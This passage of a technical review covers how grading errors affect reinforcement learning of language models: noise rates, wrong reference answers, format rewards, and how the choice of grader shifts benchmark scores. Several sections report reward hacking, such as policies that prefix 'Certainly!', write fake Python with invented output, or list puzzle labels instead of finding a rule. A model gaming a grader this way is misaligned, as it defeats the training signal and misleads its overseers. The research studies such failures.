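Rad and colleagues extend this result to a full training run. In their simplest model, the policy has one right and one wrong way to answer a problem. The probability p of the right one changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above 0, p rises towards 1. If J is 0, p stays where it is on average, and if J is negative, the policy learns to give wrong answers. A grader with J = 0.5 should need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one but arrive at the same place. Rad and colleagues summarise this as noise changing the rate of learning and not its fate.

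They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem. A full set of tests gave the true verdict, and the code then reversed some verdicts at random. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Change |
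|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts, and the gains are roughly proportional to J. But training stopped after two passes through the data, so the experiment shows that the noisy runs learned more slowly, not that they would eventually have caught up. A team with a fixed training budget would have ended up with a worse model.

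The fall at J = −0.1 is steep for a value so close to 0. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which the length limit cut off. Those responses scored 0 whether or not their reasoning was sound, which would have lowered J further.

Of the two runs with J = 0.3, the one whose grader made only false negatives scored 1.4 points higher. The standard deviation offers a better explanation for this than the result Rad and colleagues connect it with. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, in groups of eight, the grader with only false negatives preserves 33% of the gap that a perfect grader would give, and the one with only false positives preserves 27%. The result Rad and colleagues cite is another of their own and concerns the end of training, when the remaining error shrinks as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them. It favors the grader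 with only false positives, so it can't explain the difference.

### Reversing the rewards of whole problems

A model can learn even when many of its rewards are wrong, as Lv, Xie and colleagues showed in the much-cited *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems, with four rollouts per problem, and reversed all four rewards for a random share of the problems. With 40% of problems reversed, recall is 0.6 and the false positive rate is 0.4, so J is 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% reversed, J is 0, and training failed.

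These scores overstate how much the policy learned from noisy verdicts. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its score peaked at 70.21% before its responses grew too long to finish, so most of the rise from 5% didn't depend on knowing which answers were right. With accurate verdicts, the policy scored 5.6 points higher than with the phrase rewards. With verdicts reversed on 40% of problems, it scored 1.8 points higher, or about nine problems out of 500. By that measure, the noise removed about two-thirds of the benefit of checking answers.

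Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on code. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems, sampling 16 programs per problem and rewarding each program with the share of the problem's three tests that it passed. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed chance that they would reverse every test result for all 16 programs. The table shows the average reward on 90 other problems near the end of training, graded without noise. Each row averages three to six runs, and the untrained model scored 0.487.

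| Groups reversed | J | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

The loss is small up to 30%, although the 95% confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

#### Why reversing a whole group does less harm

Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, there are four correct updates for every reversed one, so the average update is 60% of what it would be without grading errors. If every rollout in a group passed, the rewards are still equal after the reversal, so the group's advantages in GRPO are still zero.

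If grades were reversed for individual rollouts rather than whole groups, at a rate of 10%, a group of 16 correct rollouts would have an 81% chance of containing at least one false rejection, and each group that did would produce an update based only on the error. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the grades of 10% of individual rollouts lowered Qwen3-8B's best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups, though they ran the individual-rollout condition only twice.

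Lv and colleagues assumed the opposite. They expected errors in individual rollouts to matter little, so they reversed the grades for whole problems. The training algorithm may explain the disagreement. They used PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's average. If the policy always solves a problem, reversing its grades can penalise all four correct rollouts under PPO, but the policy would learn nothing from them under GRPO.

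#### The format penalty

Plesner and colleagues' policies may be less tolerant of grading noise than they appear, because the noise never changed the reward of −0.25 for a response without a properly marked code block. Even with the grades reversed in half the groups, a response with code had an expected reward of 0.5, compared with −0.25 for one without. The policy could therefore learn to finish its response and present its code properly, regardless of the test results.

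The runs at J = 0 peaked at an average of 0.599, well above the starting score, before falling. Gains in format probably explain the rise. Many early responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so better format alone could raise the score a lot. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell gains in format from gains in programming from their records. The same limitation applies to the other noise levels.

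They also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 settings with a single random seed. The best score was 0.878 with a false positive rate of 0.5 and a false negative rate of 0.05, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. For each group of programs, the code made one random draw for whether to fail every program that had passed, and another for whether to pass every program that had failed. If only one of these happened, every program in the group got the same reward and the tests provided no signal. If both happened, every advantage changed sign. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so the difference in scores is due to chance and doesn't show that false positives are worse. Gupta and Joshi cite this study as advice to prioritise precision, but its current version doesn't support that advice.

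### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

Random errors did much more harm in *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, by El Mansouri and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi report that random reversals lowered final scores in that study by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The training used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. It also left out ratio clipping, the usual limit on how much one batch can change the probability of a token. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the training set-up.

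The KL penalty could make some of the loss permanent. It pulls the policy towards its starting point, and the policy settles where that pull balances the push from the rewards. J scales that push, so a noisier grader weakens it and leaves the policy closer to where it began. In Rad and colleagues' equation, with one choice of penalty strength, a policy that starts by solving a problem half the time settles at 85% with a perfect grader and at 62% with a grader that reverses 40% of verdicts. Neither Rad and colleagues' experiments nor the other two studies used a KL penalty.

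### Wrong answers that the policy already gives

*Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang, seems to contradict the studies that found that learning tolerates grading errors. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 1.5 points across five math benchmarks when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, and 9.8 points when all were wrong. The trained model also became less likely than the original to solve a problem at least once in several attempts.

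The results are compatible because the errors caused by a wrong reference answer are systematic, not random. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a problem 50% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time and other wrong answers 20% of the time. If the dataset stores that common wrong answer, the grader rejects every correct rollout and accepts 60% of the incorrect ones. J is then −0.6, and training moves the policy towards the stored wrong answer. If the policy never produced the stored answer, the problem would only waste computation. As *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* notes, a label affects training only if the policy can produce rollouts that match it.

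Averaging J over the dataset hides this. If one problem in ten has J = −0.6 and the rest have perfect grading, the average J is 0.84, almost the same as the string matcher's 0.85. The string matcher would slow learning a little, but the wrong references would teach the policy, on every pass through the data, to repeat one mistake on each affected problem.

In Lv and colleagues' runs, by contrast, scores levelled off within 150 steps of 128 problems each, about a third of the training set. The policy was seldom trained twice on the same problem with reversed grading, and the effects of training on different problems could cancel out.

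False negatives also distorted earlier experiments with wrong labels. Researchers typically get wrong labels by taking answers that the grader rejected, but some of those answers are right. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of one set of supposedly wrong labels were correct and had been rejected because the original reference was incomplete or the comparison code failed. Xin (2026) writes in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that Zhu and Kang showed that this contamination explained earlier claims that models can learn from entirely wrong labels.

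### Errors that cluster within a group

All the rollouts in a group answer the same problem, so they often write their answers in the same form. If the answer is an interval and the grader can't parse it in one rollout, it will probably fail on the others too. Xin measured this in 24,998 groups of eight responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B to problems from GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath-103K. The correlation between grading errors in the same group was 0.53. A correlation of 0 would mean that errors are no more alike within groups than between them, and 1 would mean that the grader's verdicts in each group are either all right or all wrong.

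Survey statisticians convert such a correlation into an effective sample size. For a group of eight,

$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} = 1.70$$

so eight rollouts provide about as much information about the grader's errors as 1.7 independent ones would. The correlation was near 0 for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and between 0.66 and 0.69 for intervals and square roots.

Correlated errors don't by themselves invalidate the derivation. Subtracting the average leaves J(c − p) in expectation even if all eight errors occur together, and Plesner and colleagues' policies did better when errors affected whole groups. But those errors occurred at random each time. A grader that can't read intervals fails on the same problems every time, so its recall varies between problems, whereas the derivation assumes it is constant.

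A grader with a recall of 0.86 might accept 86% of correct rollouts on every problem, in which case the policy learns them all a little more slowly. Or it might accept every correct rollout on 86% of problems and none on the rest, in which case the policy learns nothing from the rest, however long training continues. Real graders are presumably somewhere in between.

The figure of 0.53 is a weak guide to where grading errors occur, because Xin computed errors from the verdicts of rule-based graders rather than from human labels. Xin also acknowledges that some of the clustering may come from the difficulty of the problems. Switching among four rule-based graders had little practical effect, changing the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups. However, that comparison can't detect errors that all four graders share.

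### Correcting the update for known error rates

A team that knows its grader's error rates can try to correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

**The backward correction** needs both error rates. It reverses the equation for the expected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - F}{J}$$

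For the string matcher, an accepted rollout gets (1 − 0.01)/0.85 = 1.16 and a rejected one gets −0.01. Correct rollouts then average exactly 1 and incorrect ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The corrected rewards are noisy when J is small. If the grader reverses 40% of verdicts, each correct rollout gets either 3 or −2, and the rewards approach the right average only over many rollouts.

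Subtracting the group's average from these corrected rewards only multiplies the original advantages by 1/J, which a higher learning rate would also do. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels this factor. Gupta and Joshi note that both corrections must therefore come after GRPO's normalisation.

**The forward correction** needs only the false negative rate. It reweights the rollouts so that the average update points in the right direction, without trying to recover the true reward. For example, if the false negative rate is 0.14, each accepted rollout can get a weight of +0.14 and each rejected one −0.86, whatever the false positive rate is. A correct rollout then averages 0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.86 = 0. An incorrect one averages −J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and this is negative for any grader that is better than chance. Training therefore shifts probability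 from wrong answers to correct ones.

The false negative rate is also practical to measure during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimated it by sending about 10% of the rule-based grader's rejections to a small language model. When they added false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues measured their reward models' error rates on labelled examples, and the correction based on those rates gained up to 6.7 points on math.

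Neither method can correct errors that vary from problem to problem in ways the estimated rates don't capture. When Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on their wrong labels, it failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped. A single rate for the whole dataset can't reverse the update on just the problems where J is negative. The corrections also do nothing for a group in which the grader rejected every correct rollout, because all the rewards are the same.

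For a typical math grader, fixing the verdicts makes more sense than correcting the update. A team that already sends a tenth of its rejections to a second model can send the rest too, as TinyV does for about 6% more training time. This recovers the lost rewards and gains about as much as correcting the update did with real graders. Correcting the update makes more sense when a team can't run a better grader.

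### A narrow evidence base

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several of the main results come from a single run.

Qwen models are poorly suited to measuring tolerance to noise because some improve with almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME. MATH-500 may have been in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this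 prior exposure would explain, and some attribute the gain to ratio clipping or to the model's general strength.

The few results from other models are mixed. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards of 30% of problems, although J was still 0.4. Egashira and colleagues found that an OLMo model ended with a lower score than it did without noise when the grader randomly rejected half of its correct answers. In Plesner and colleagues' tests, GLM4-9B scored slightly higher with 10% of groups reversed (0.895) than without noise (0.884). Cai and colleagues also found damage outside the training task. After training with uncorrected errors, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

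## How models adapt their output to a faulty grader

Many grading errors depend on a feature of the output, such as the notation of the answer or the presence of a particular word. Egashira and colleagues call these errors systematic. The policy can learn to produce features that make wrong answers pass and to avoid features that make correct answers fail, so the grader's error rates can change during training even though its code stays the same. When an overloaded machine fails correct programs at random, however, the policy can't learn to avoid the failures.

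### Planting errors in a perfect grader

Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. In most runs, they added one faulty rule to a perfect grader. The table shows each policy's accuracy on another 500 problems, graded without the faulty rule.

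| Rule added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Reject a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accept a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject any output containing `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Reject any output without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accept any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
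| Accept any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accept any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The sequence `\[` opens a displayed equation in LaTeX, and the models often use it. When the grader rejected every output that contained `\[`, the models first stopped using it, then improved at arithmetic and finished within half a point of the runs with a perfect grader. Egashira and colleagues call this pattern a delay. When the grader instead rejected every output without `\[`, OLMo finished 9 points behind, so a delay can still lower final accuracy if training stops at a fixed step.

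They also tried a much harsher rule, which rejected any output that a language-detection program classified as English. At first, this rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to fill its responses with repetitive English words, which the detector mistakenly classified as not English. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but after a longer delay. The accuracy curve alone would not have shown either change in the responses.

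False positives did more lasting damage. When the grader accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one, by about step 50 nearly all the wrong answers were close enough to pass. Most groups then had four equal rewards and gave no training signal, so accuracy stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Part of the earlier gain may have been superficial, because sampling less randomly from the untrained Qwen model raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

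The rule that accepted "Certainly" also caused a plateau. The policy learned to begin with "Certainly!" and then solve the problem in the usual way. Every such response passed, so the reward did not encourage the policy to make fewer mistakes.

With "python" as the accepted word, accuracy collapsed. The policy could have added the word to a normal solution, but instead it learned to write Python-like code, which it had no means of running, and make up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one response gave −33.054. (The often-quoted fall from 85.6% to 0.6% compares two separate runs. The policy that collapsed had started at 20.6%.)

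### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

GRPO and similar methods reinforce every token of an accepted rollout, so rewarding a word also reinforces whatever the policy usually writes with it. Egashira and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how often the triggering words appear before training and whether the outputs that contain them are better or worse than those that don't.

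They measure the second with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect grader would give the outputs containing the trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A*_i is the advantage of output i under a perfect grader. Suppose four outputs in a group of eight are correct, so that correct ones have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in three outputs and two of them are correct, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If only one of the three is correct, the conditional advantage is −0.33.

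To test this account, they took phrases of three tokens that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs before training. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a grader that accepted any output containing one particular phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Accepted phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
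| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve problems without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt without answering |

A phrase associated with good answers spreads along with them, and accuracy levels off once most responses contain it. A common phrase associated with bad answers causes a collapse. A less common one tends to disappear because the policy first learns other ways to solve problems.

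The explanation for the last case is incomplete. The grader accepts every output that contains the phrase, so GRPO never gives such an output a negative advantage. The phrase can become rarer only if training strengthens other ways of answering faster. Whether that happens would be hard to predict from a few measurements before training.

### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

The phrase "reason step by" appeared in about one output in eight before training, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a far higher error rate, yet OLMo still reached 87.4% with it. Youden's J, which predicts the direction of learning when errors are random, also fails to predict these results. J was near 0 at the start for the rule against English, but the policies recovered.

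In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, allowing only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. Accepting errors on just one side appears to have pushed the policies towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

The effect of a trick also depends on how reliably it works. When outputs containing "python" passed 80% of the time instead of always, the policies learned slowly but did not collapse completely. At 50%, they didn't exploit the rule, and training was nearly normal. This is likely because a policy trained with a perfect grader solves 86% to 94% of these problems, so correct arithmetic can eventually earn more reward than a trick that works 50% or even 80% of the time.

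A trigger also has no effect if the policy never produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the base models did not harm it.

That model was more vulnerable to a grader that accepted near misses. Its training stalled when the grader accepted answers within one part in 10,000, the tolerance in the Qwen2.5-Math grader, and its accuracy fell under every looser tolerance that Egashira and colleagues tried. Sums with several decimal places produce many near misses, so the damage would probably be smaller on problems with short whole-number answers.

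Using a perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to let most of the stalled runs keep improving, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader then accepted every answer, so it gave no training signal, while the perfect grader continued to reward correct answers.

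The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the experiments cover only one simple task with planted errors. Evidence from less artificial graders is consistent with this pattern. Besides the policies that learned to submit empty symbols to a model grader, Gupta and Joshi describe models trained on logic puzzles that required finding a rule. The checker was ordinary code that tested only the labels the rule assigned to the examples. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

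### Learning where to put the answer

An extractor that reads only boxed answers rejects every correct answer without a box. The policy can easily avoid this systematic error by boxing its answers.

*MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, states that in the first steps of reinforcement learning, the base model mainly learned to satisfy the answer extractor, for example by using `\boxed{}` for mathematics. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used answer tags instead of a box and rewarded only exact matches with the reference answer. With a suitable prompt, its base model often used the tags from the beginning, and it quickly learned to use them more consistently without a separate reward for format.

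The habit of boxing answers carries over to questions outside the training data. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, using multiple-choice questions from subjects other than mathematics. Among responses with a clearly stated answer, 26.6% contained a box before training and 58.3% after. On questions where neither model reached the length limit, the shares were 34.7% and 81.9%. Before reinforcement learning, the models usually stated their answers in plain text.

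Not every model learns to box its answers without being asked. Lyu found that Qwen2.5-32B already boxed nearly every answer when asked to. After training with DAPO, it rarely used a box unless the prompt requested one. DAPO's own prompt asks for a line beginning with "Answer:", which may be why the model didn't acquire the habit.

A learned format can be hard to change. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) trained models to box their answers and then asked for a different format. The models followed such requests less well than before training, and when they failed, they usually still boxed the answer. Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score from 11.1% to 75.4% as measured by a strict scorer, but by only 4.6 points as measured by a lenient one. Most of the strict gain therefore came from the change in format rather than better arithmetic.

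A model that learns to put its answers in a box causes no harm if the software that uses it expects one. The box becomes a nuisance when a user asks for a bare number or a table, so a sensible precaution is to vary the requested format during training and have the extractor look for the format each prompt requests.

### Separate rewards for format

Many training runs also reward format. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives sample code that awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0.3 for an answer the extractor can find and 0.2 for including the word "Step" or "Therefore". A response that says only "Therefore, the answer is \boxed{7}" earns half a point even if 7 is wrong.

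On a hard problem, that half point can determine the whole update. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but four have both features and four have neither. The first four get a reward of 0.5 and the others get 0, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1 respectively. It would give the same advantages if four answers were right and four were wrong.

Reducing the format rewards to a tenth would not help in this group. The rewards would be 0.05 and 0, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1. With Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, the advantages would fall from ±0.25 to ±0.025.

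#### When only the format counts

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded it only for putting its answer between tags. The share of correctly formatted responses rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, based on the last number in each response, fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

Most of the accuracy loss came by step 20, when format compliance was 0.968 and accuracy was 0.060. Accuracy must have fallen mainly while the policy was learning the format, perhaps because it used the tags in a way that left out useful working. The researcher instead suggests that no signal remained to protect accuracy once every response earned the full format reward, but a reward that no longer varies can't cause much further change.

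When the same model was trained with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. These are single runs of a very small model, evaluated on 50 problems, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

Rewarding format alone can also raise accuracy. Lyu cites an experiment in which rewarding any boxed expression raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Conditional advantage may explain this. If the model tends to box its answers when it has worked through a problem carefully, rewarding the box also encourages careful work. Some of the gain could also have come from correct answers that the evaluation had previously failed to extract.

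#### Strict penalties and weak base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared two rewards for training base models. One depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the other gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, such as one without a box.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* describes training runs that penalized correct solutions in the wrong format. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under this penalty. Its responses quickly became longer, but its accuracy did not improve. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy declined and its reasoning became much shorter. The paper attributes both failures to the penalty, which discourages a model from exploring different ways to reason.

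That explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which seldom broke the format at first. Two models are too few to establish how strong a base model must be to tolerate such a penalty. Still, the result is a good reason not to penalize a correct but unboxed answer more heavily than a wrong one in a box, as the third reward in the table below does. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Reward | Correct, boxed | Correct, no box | Wrong, boxed | Wrong, no box |
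|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict extraction, no format reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient extraction, plus 0.2 for a box | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Penalty of −1 for a missing box | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lenient extraction, plus 0.2 for a box if correct | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### The case for rewarding format

A consistent format makes extraction more reliable, and a format reward can teach that format before the policy has solved any problems. If all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong, the accuracy reward gives no signal, but a format reward can still distinguish rollouts that use the format from those that don't. The format reward matters most when the policy almost never uses the format.

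Formatting is part of the skill in some tasks, such as calling external tools, where another program must be able to read the output. NVlabs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on this task with rewards for format and correctness. GRPO raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 4.7% to 76.3% and accuracy from 17.9% to 30.2%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, accuracy reached 29.3%, but no responses were correctly formatted. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so removing the division may have left the format reward with too little influence.

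A format reward also loses its effect once every rollout in a group uses the format, because they all receive the same bonus and subtracting the group's average removes it. The risk is therefore greatest early in training, when some rollouts use the format and few are correct.

### Limiting the harm

Supervised examples can teach the format before reinforcement learning starts, which avoids a separate reward, but the content of the examples matters. *MiMo* tried light supervised training to teach its base model the answer format. The resulting policy started ahead, but after 500 steps of reinforcement learning it fell behind the one trained directly from the base model.

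*SimpleRL-Zoo* found a similar effect after training Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions. This supervised training raised accuracy at first but lowered the maximum it later reached, and 500 steps did more harm than 100. The trained policies also checked their work less often.

These results don't rule out supervised training before reinforcement learning. MiMo-7B-RL, which had much heavier supervised training first, reached 68.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.4% for the version trained directly from the base model. Short solutions may teach the policy to stop reasoning early as well as teaching it the format. A safer set of examples would keep the policy's own correct reasoning at full length and change only the format of the final answer.

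Lowering the weight of an easy reward is less dependable. NVlabs tested this with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, which a policy can learn much faster than mathematics. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The experiment concerned length, but a format reward is also easy to learn. GRPO's normalisation also cancels the weight entirely in any group where responses differ only in format.

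Verma recommends rewarding format only when the answer is correct, which in code means multiplying the format and correctness rewards instead of adding them. A wrong answer then gets no reward for being boxed, so formatting alone can't raise the policy's reward while its accuracy stays near zero.

NVlabs applied the same idea to its length reward. With GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 50.2% when any short response earned the reward and 53.3% when only correct short responses did. The change also raised the share of responses that exceeded the length limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. Accuracy is the better priority for a math policy that can usually produce a readable answer, though a team that needs strict compliance with the limit may not accept so many long responses.

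Under this rule, the policy learns format mostly from problems it can already solve. If all eight rollouts are correct and four use a box, the rewards are 1.2 and 1, and GRPO makes the boxed ones more likely. If four rollouts are wrong, two are correct with a box and two are correct without one, the advantages are about −0.99, +1.17 and +0.81, respectively. Correctness then affects the advantage much more than format does, and the unboxed correct answers still become more likely.

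The drawback is that a group with no correct answers again provides no training signal, so the policy loses the faster start that a separate format reward can give. A strict extractor has the same limitation and already rewards only answers that are both correct and boxed, so adding a format bonus would do almost nothing. If a policy rarely uses the required format, better first steps are a clearer prompt, an extractor that also accepts the policy's usual format, or a small set of full-length supervised examples.

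## Gains that depend on which grader measures them

A policy that learns to box its answers will score higher on any test that grades only boxed answers, even if it solves no more problems than before. A higher benchmark score after training can therefore reflect better mathematics, answers that are easier for the grader to parse, or both.

### Splitting a gain into its parts

If a share a of the responses is correct, and the evaluation grader has recall R and false positive rate F, the measured accuracy is

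$$m = aR + (1-a)F$$

Suppose training raises true accuracy from 60% to 62%, and the evaluation grader reads only boxed answers and never accepts a wrong one. Before training, the policy often leaves out the box, so the grader's recall, the fraction of correct answers it accepts, is 0.70. After training, recall is 0.98. The measured score rises from 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% to 0.62 × 0.98 = 61%, so a 2-point improvement looks like a 19-point improvement.

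The change in the score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\Delta m = \bar{J}\,\Delta a + \bar{a}\,\Delta R + (1-\bar{a})\,\Delta F$$

Δ is the change during training, a bar marks the average of the values before and after, and J is Youden's J. In the example, better mathematics contributes 0.84 × 2 = 1.7 points and higher recall contributes 0.61 × 28 = 17.1 points. The ΔF term is zero here, but it can be large if the same grader supplies the reward and measures the result, because the policy may have learned to trigger that grader's false positives.

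A mismatch between the training and evaluation answer formats can also hide a gain. Suppose true accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the training prompt asks for an "Answer:" line and the evaluation grader looks for boxed answers. If the policy boxes fewer of its answers and the grader's recall (the share of correct answers it marks correct) falls from 0.98 to 0.80, the score falls from 58.8% to 56%.

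### Several scores for one set of answers

Both effects appear in one experiment in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou generated eight responses to each MATH-500 problem with Qwen3-8B and graded the same 4,000 responses in three ways. The DAPO grader gave 18.55%, a version that also read boxed answers gave 78.15%, and Math-Verify gave 96.35%.

The prompt, which came with the DAPO problems, included an instruction to begin the last line with "Answer:". Qwen3 had learned to box its answers and often gave its answer only in a box. The DAPO grader searches the last 300 characters for "Answer:", so it found no answer in most responses. Accepting boxed answers as well raised the score by 59.6 points.

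Math-Verify added another 18.2 points, mostly by matching equivalent answers written differently, such as `0.5` and `\frac{1}{2}`. On AIME 2024, where every answer is an integer, it added only 2.5 points. Zhou reports no human check of the newly accepted answers. In one published example, Math-Verify accepts x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)², which would be wrong if the question asked for the factored form.

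The choice of grader also changed which model scored higher. Qwen3-14B led Qwen3-8B by 16.5 points under the DAPO grader, but trailed it by 6.4 points when the grader also extracted boxed answers and by 1.8 points under Math-Verify.

#### After training

Zhou then graded both models after 100 steps of CRISP, a method that trains a model to imitate the responses it gives when asked to be brief. CRISP cut Qwen3-8B's typical response from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. It also led the models to write their answers in plainer notation and with more "Answer:" lines.

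| Grader | Qwen3-8B before | After | Change | Qwen3-14B before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 18.55 | 84.97 | +66.42 | 35.05 | 84.17 | +49.12 |
| DAPO, also reading boxes | 78.15 | 85.70 | +7.55 | 71.73 | 84.55 | +12.82 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35 | 93.00 | −3.35 | 94.53 | 91.00 | −3.53 |
| Math-Verify, also reading "Answer:" lines | 96.4 to 97.1 | 96.2 | −0.9 to −0.1 | 94.5 to 95.3 | 96.5 | +1.2 to +1.9 |

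The fall under Math-Verify came mainly from extraction errors. Many of the trained models' responses ended with an "Answer:" line and no box. Outside LaTeX, Math-Verify's default search recognises only numbers and simple arithmetic, so it missed answers such as "Evelyn" and sets written in plain text. Zhou added a second pass that puts the text after "Answer:" in a box and runs Math-Verify again. This recovered 129 of the 4,000 responses from the trained 8B model and 219 from the 14B model.

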